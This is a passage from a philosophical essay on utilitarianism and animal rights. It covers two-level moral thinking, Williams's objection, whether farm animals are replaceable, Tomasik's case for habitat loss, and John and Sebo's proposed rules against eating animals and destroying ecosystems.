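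Varner gives another reply when he discusses a doctor who could kill one patient and save five others with the organs. He argues that real doctors know so little about the consequences that they should never consider it, so it doesn't matter what utilitarianism implies about an invented case in which they know everything. Berkey finds this kind of reply effective against many objections to utilitarianism. It works less well for the cow. Hardly anyone doubts that doctors who killed their patients would do enormous harm, whereas the effects of meat on attitudes were small in the experiments, and a real society might find a way to remove them.

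### Obeying a rule that one regards as a device

Bernard Williams thought that two-level utilitarians faced a problem even if the facts never changed. Hare wanted people to feel bound by their principles but to remember, in quiet moments, that the principles are only a means to good results. Delon quotes Williams's argument that a disposition can play the role utilitarians give it "only if the agent does not see his character purely instrumentally." A kind man responds to the animal in front of him, and he would stop seeing it as a kind man does if he thought of his kindness as a device for raising total welfare. Williams added in 1988 that our moral responses are "a way of seeing the situation," which we cannot combine with the archangel's.

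Hare anticipated the objection in 1981. He wrote that a commander in battle can think at the same time about tactical details, the overall aim of victory and the principles he learned in training. Hare saw no reason why moral thinking should be different. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a commander who keeps troops in reserve never has to value the reserve for itself. The commander's loyalty to his soldiers is a closer parallel. If he regarded that loyalty purely as a way to make them fight harder, they would probably notice, and he might abandon them once they were no longer useful.

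Varner answers Williams with evidence from psychology. Berkey explains that Varner draws on Daniel Kahneman and Joshua Greene to argue that people can reason in Hare's two ways and to some extent already do. Kahneman distinguished fast, automatic, emotional thinking from slow, deliberate reasoning. Greene compared the two to a camera's automatic settings, for everyday use, and its manual mode, for unusual conditions. On this account, a person can recoil from killing an animal without thinking about total welfare, and examine that reaction later.

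The philosopher Dale Miller also defends Hare, arguing that we can switch between the two ways of thinking. A man insulted by a friend can choose to see the insult as a doctor might, as a result of tiredness or drink, but he will soon feel annoyed again. If moral feelings return so easily, Williams would have to show that a two-level utilitarian always thinks in both ways at once.

Delon grants that such feelings are resilient and that Williams may have been wrong about this, but he thinks the research supports Hare less than Varner supposes. The research shows that people think in two ways, but it doesn't show that their automatic reactions are the ones careful reflection would have chosen. Greene himself stresses how unreliable these reactions can be. For example, we feel alarm at the thought of harming someone, but not when the harm is only a side effect. Delon also asks how a person who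 has started to calculate can tell when to go back to trusting her reactions, since she can't rely on the reactions themselves for this.

Williams thought a utilitarian could return from the utilitarian point of view to the ordinary one, but he complained that her thoughts "are not stable under reflection." This matters most when following a rule means giving something up. A believer in rights who asks herself why she is refusing a stew will think about the sheep. A two-level utilitarian may think about her own habits and her neighbours' attitudes, and those reasons are easier to dispute. The survey of lapsed vegetarians gives this worry a little support. People who gave up meat only for their health, and so treated abstaining as a means to something else, were more likely to go back to eating it. But a utilitarian who wants to prevent suffering also has a moral motive, so she may be more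 like the people who persisted.

### Respecting an animal that one could replace

Delon uses Williams's objection against humane farming. Hare and Varner want ordinary people to respect farm animals and also to accept that farmers may kill and replace them. Delon doubts that most people can do both. Psychologists have found that people recognise a wrong by picturing someone who does harm and a vulnerable victim who suffers it, so a person who respects a cow will tend to see her slaughter as a harm to her. To accept the slaughter, he has to believe that she loses nothing important, and if he likes beef, he will be too ready to believe it.

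Keeping the replaceability argument among philosophers would not help. Delon thinks that people who can buy one animal's meat in place of another's will see the animals as interchangeable whether or not they have heard the argument.

Delon argues that pet owners who get another dog when one they love dies are not a counterexample, because they grieve for the first dog, remember it as an individual, and want a new companion rather than a substitute. A farmer's dealings with a cow end when she dies, and another cow will do just as well. Markets would work less efficiently if farmers bonded with each animal as people do with their pets.

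He finds it plausible that some ranchers could care about bison for their own sake and still have them killed and replaced, sincerely believing that death violates no interest that matters morally. He doubts that this would work for shoppers, who never meet the animals, but would welcome evidence that he is wrong.

This argument damages the case for humane farming much more than the case for strict rules. A woman who never eats animals does not have to think of them as replaceable in everyday life. If she accepts Hare's theory, she has to think so when she reflects on it, but Berkey explains that on Hare's view all beings, including persons, are replaceable at the critical level. If parents can accept this in theory and still love their children as before, a vegetarian can presumably accept it and still care about cows as before.

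### Effects that arise only among humans

Brian Tomasik, a utilitarian who gives priority to preventing extreme suffering, thinks consequentialists have weaker reasons for strict rules protecting animals than for strict rules protecting people. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he lists the good effects of refusing to sacrifice people to increase total welfare, and argues that most of them depend on abilities that few other animals have.

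Fear is the clearest example. Suppose a hospital kills one patient to save five others, a net gain of four lives. If the news frightens five people with treatable illnesses into staying at home, where they die, the killing has done more harm than good. But killing one mouse to save five frightens no other mice unless they are there to see it. Promises, likewise, are useful only with those who understand them. Most wild animals also have no trusting relationship with us to betray, though a pet dog does.

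Tomasik finds only two reasons for strict rules that clearly apply to animals as well as people. Such rules guard against serious miscalculation, and they stop people from using the greater good as a pretext for serving themselves. He considers both reasons important, but thinks the case for strict rules loses most of its strength when applied to animals. He therefore sees a surprising amount of sense in "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people," the slogan that Nozick discussed. Species itself makes no difference to him. He thinks human slavery is worse than keeping animals because slaves understand their position and feel degraded by it, and he doubts that an animal with an idyllic life on a farm would feel the same.

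John and Sebo, by contrast, think exceptions should be about as rare as they are for human rights. Their argument relies on an effect that Tomasik discusses separately from the ones he lists. Killing animals changes the attitudes of the people who do it or pay for it, and they pass those attitudes on to others. This effect arises in human society, but the animals suffer from it.

The two reasons that Tomasik keeps may also be stronger for animals than for people. A person whom others plan to sacrifice can protest or go to court, and his relatives will question the calculation. An animal cannot check the calculation, and the people who make it usually stand to gain.

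These points support a strict rule against killing animals for food, where people gain little, but they do not show that exceptions should be as rare as they are for human rights. A utilitarian should expect the two rules to differ, because much of the case against sacrificing patients is the fear it would cause among other patients. John and Sebo are unsure how far their argument extends to research, where the gains can be much larger.

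Most people seem to agree with Tomasik that animals and humans call for different rules. In ten studies with 4,662 participants, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (*Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people*) found that people more readily accepted harming a few animals to save a larger number than doing the same to humans. They attributed the difference to a weaker general aversion to harming animals. This does not show that people are right, since living among meat-eaters may have weakened that aversion.

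The result raises a doubt about one step in John and Sebo's argument. They suggest that meat-eaters reason roughly that nobody may kill a being with moral standing for other people's benefit, that we kill animals for our benefit, and that animals must therefore lack that standing. But if many people think an animal can matter and that we may still sacrifice it to save more animals, they could accept some life-saving experiments without lowering their opinion of the animals.

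### Wild animals and the loss of their habitats

John and Sebo cite estimates of between ten trillion and ten quadrillion vertebrates living in the wild at any time, and a quintillion or more invertebrates. Most belong to species that produce many young, nearly all of which soon die. The philosopher Oscar Horta gives the example of Atlantic cod, which spawn around two million eggs a year, of which one on average reaches adulthood. Suppose the survivor's life contains one unit of happiness. If each of the others suffers a two-millionth of a unit before it dies, their suffering cancels out that happiness, and any more outweighs it. The comparison therefore depends a good deal on whether such tiny fish feel anything.

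If most wild animals have bad lives, utilitarianism seems to favour having fewer of them. John and Sebo call this argument the Logic of the Logger. They quote Tomasik, who accepts it: "loss of wildlife habitat should in general be encouraged rather than opposed." On the website Reducing Suffering, he calls it tragic that a bulldozer crushes small animals and leaves many larger ones to starve, but he thinks clearing the land prevents far more suffering later. Ideally, he would use contraception instead, but it would be too expensive for insects and fish, whereas clearing land is often profitable.

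Tomasik acknowledges that nobody would bulldoze a town to prevent its residents' descendants from suffering. He answers that most people plausibly have good lives and that we can help the others in gentler ways, while gentler help for insects is nearly impossible. Destroying a forest also does not spread fear to animals elsewhere.

Some of his critics doubt that wild animals' suffering outweighs their enjoyment. Others point out that destroying a habitat affects other species unpredictably through the food web. John and Sebo sympathise with both replies, but they rely mainly on an argument about rules that resembles their argument against eating meat. They argue that people who destroyed animals to prevent suffering, however kind their motives, would come to see animals as expendable and more readily allow killing for their own convenience. A society that eliminated sufferers to end suffering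 might also extend the practice to disabled people. John and Sebo therefore advise consequentialists to accept, for now, a rule against destroying wild animals and ecosystems in all but the most exceptional cases.

John and Sebo are less confident about this rule than about the rule against eating animals. For farming, the direct effects and the effects on attitudes point the same way, since abolishing factory farms would spare animals great misery and, they think, lead people to care more about animals. If most wild lives are bad, the two kinds of effect conflict. Clearing a forest might make people care less about animals while preventing a great deal of suffering, and there are so many wild animals that the suffering could matter more. The evidence is also weaker, because John and Sebo have to extrapolate from experiments about meat. In a 2019 talk, Sebo called the reasons against animal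 farming decisive but said he was not sure how the considerations balance out for wild animals.

For now, John and Sebo favour research into reducing wild animals' suffering and advocacy for their moral and political standing. They think we will be able to act far more effectively in a few decades. In the meantime, people can give wild animals medical care and protect them from humans and domesticated predators. In the longer run, we might learn to live alongside wild animals and help them, look after them in huge sanctuaries, or gradually let them die out. Each of these plans could go wrong. For example, a sanctuary might turn into a zoo, and a plan to let animals die out carefully might turn into the careless destruction that humans already cause.

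Tomasik refuses to wait, saying he cannot in good conscience leave millions of animals to suffer while others worry about how his proposals might affect attitudes in the distant future. He also thinks that advocates who openly calculate how to prevent the most suffering may teach people something worth learning. John and Sebo partly agree with him. They admit that waiting has a downside, and that they might change their minds if it became clear that letting wild animals exist does more harm than hardening people's attitudes would.

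The forest's protection is therefore as conditional as the happy cow's. Many defenders of animals will think this discredits the rule, but a utilitarian will find it stranger to keep a rule known to cause more suffering than it prevents.

### What the two camps still disagree about

Sebo argues that utilitarianism may converge with animal rights significantly, though not entirely. Utilitarians who accept strict rules agree almost completely with rights theorists about farming. John and Sebo want to abolish animal agriculture, as Regan and Francione do. Sebo also supports the Nonhuman Rights Project, which asks courts to recognise chimpanzees and elephants as legal persons. He thinks society should treat animals' rights as inviolable because this will do the most good in the long run.

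Other consequentialists disagree. Hare and Varner would keep some humane farms. Tomasik considers humane slaughter and other welfare reforms the clearest ways to help farm animals, partly because he fears that promoting vegetarianism might increase the suffering of wild animals.

Even John and Sebo still disagree with Regan about what to do if an experiment on a few animals would certainly save a very large number of people. They also disagree about whether a person can act wrongly by keeping a good rule. By John and Sebo's criterion, the guest who refuses her hosts' stew acts wrongly. If clearing a forest prevented more suffering than it caused, even counting its effects on people's attitudes, John and Sebo would have to approve of it, while Regan could not use the overall reduction in suffering to justify harming the animals.

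Rights theorists who allow exceptions in emergencies avoid some of the difficulties facing both consequentialists and believers in absolute rights. They can say that killing the happy cow is wrong because of what it does to her, so no change in diners' attitudes would make it right. Williams's objection does not apply to them, because they do not regard their principle as a device for producing good effects. Unlike believers in absolute rights, they can accept killing one animal when that is the only way to save a million.

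Rights theorists who let rights give way at some threshold have to explain why a right gives way at a million and not at a thousand. A utilitarian can at least try to choose the threshold that would have the best effects. Rights theorists also have to answer Warren's doubts about inherent value, or find another basis for rights.

Wild animals are also a problem for rights theorists who accept a threshold. If an animal's right to life gives way when a million others would suffer a comparable harm, it is unclear why it would be wrong to kill a cod to prevent two million of its offspring from living short and painful lives. A rights theorist can answer that preventing a fish from hatching does not rescue it, and that a right gives way only to the claims of animals who exist or will exist anyway. This is close to the prior-existence view, which has trouble explaining what is wrong with creating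 a miserable animal. If rights theorists also count animals whose existence depends on our choice, the numbers in the wild may always exceed their threshold, and they will need the same uncertain estimates of welfare as utilitarians.
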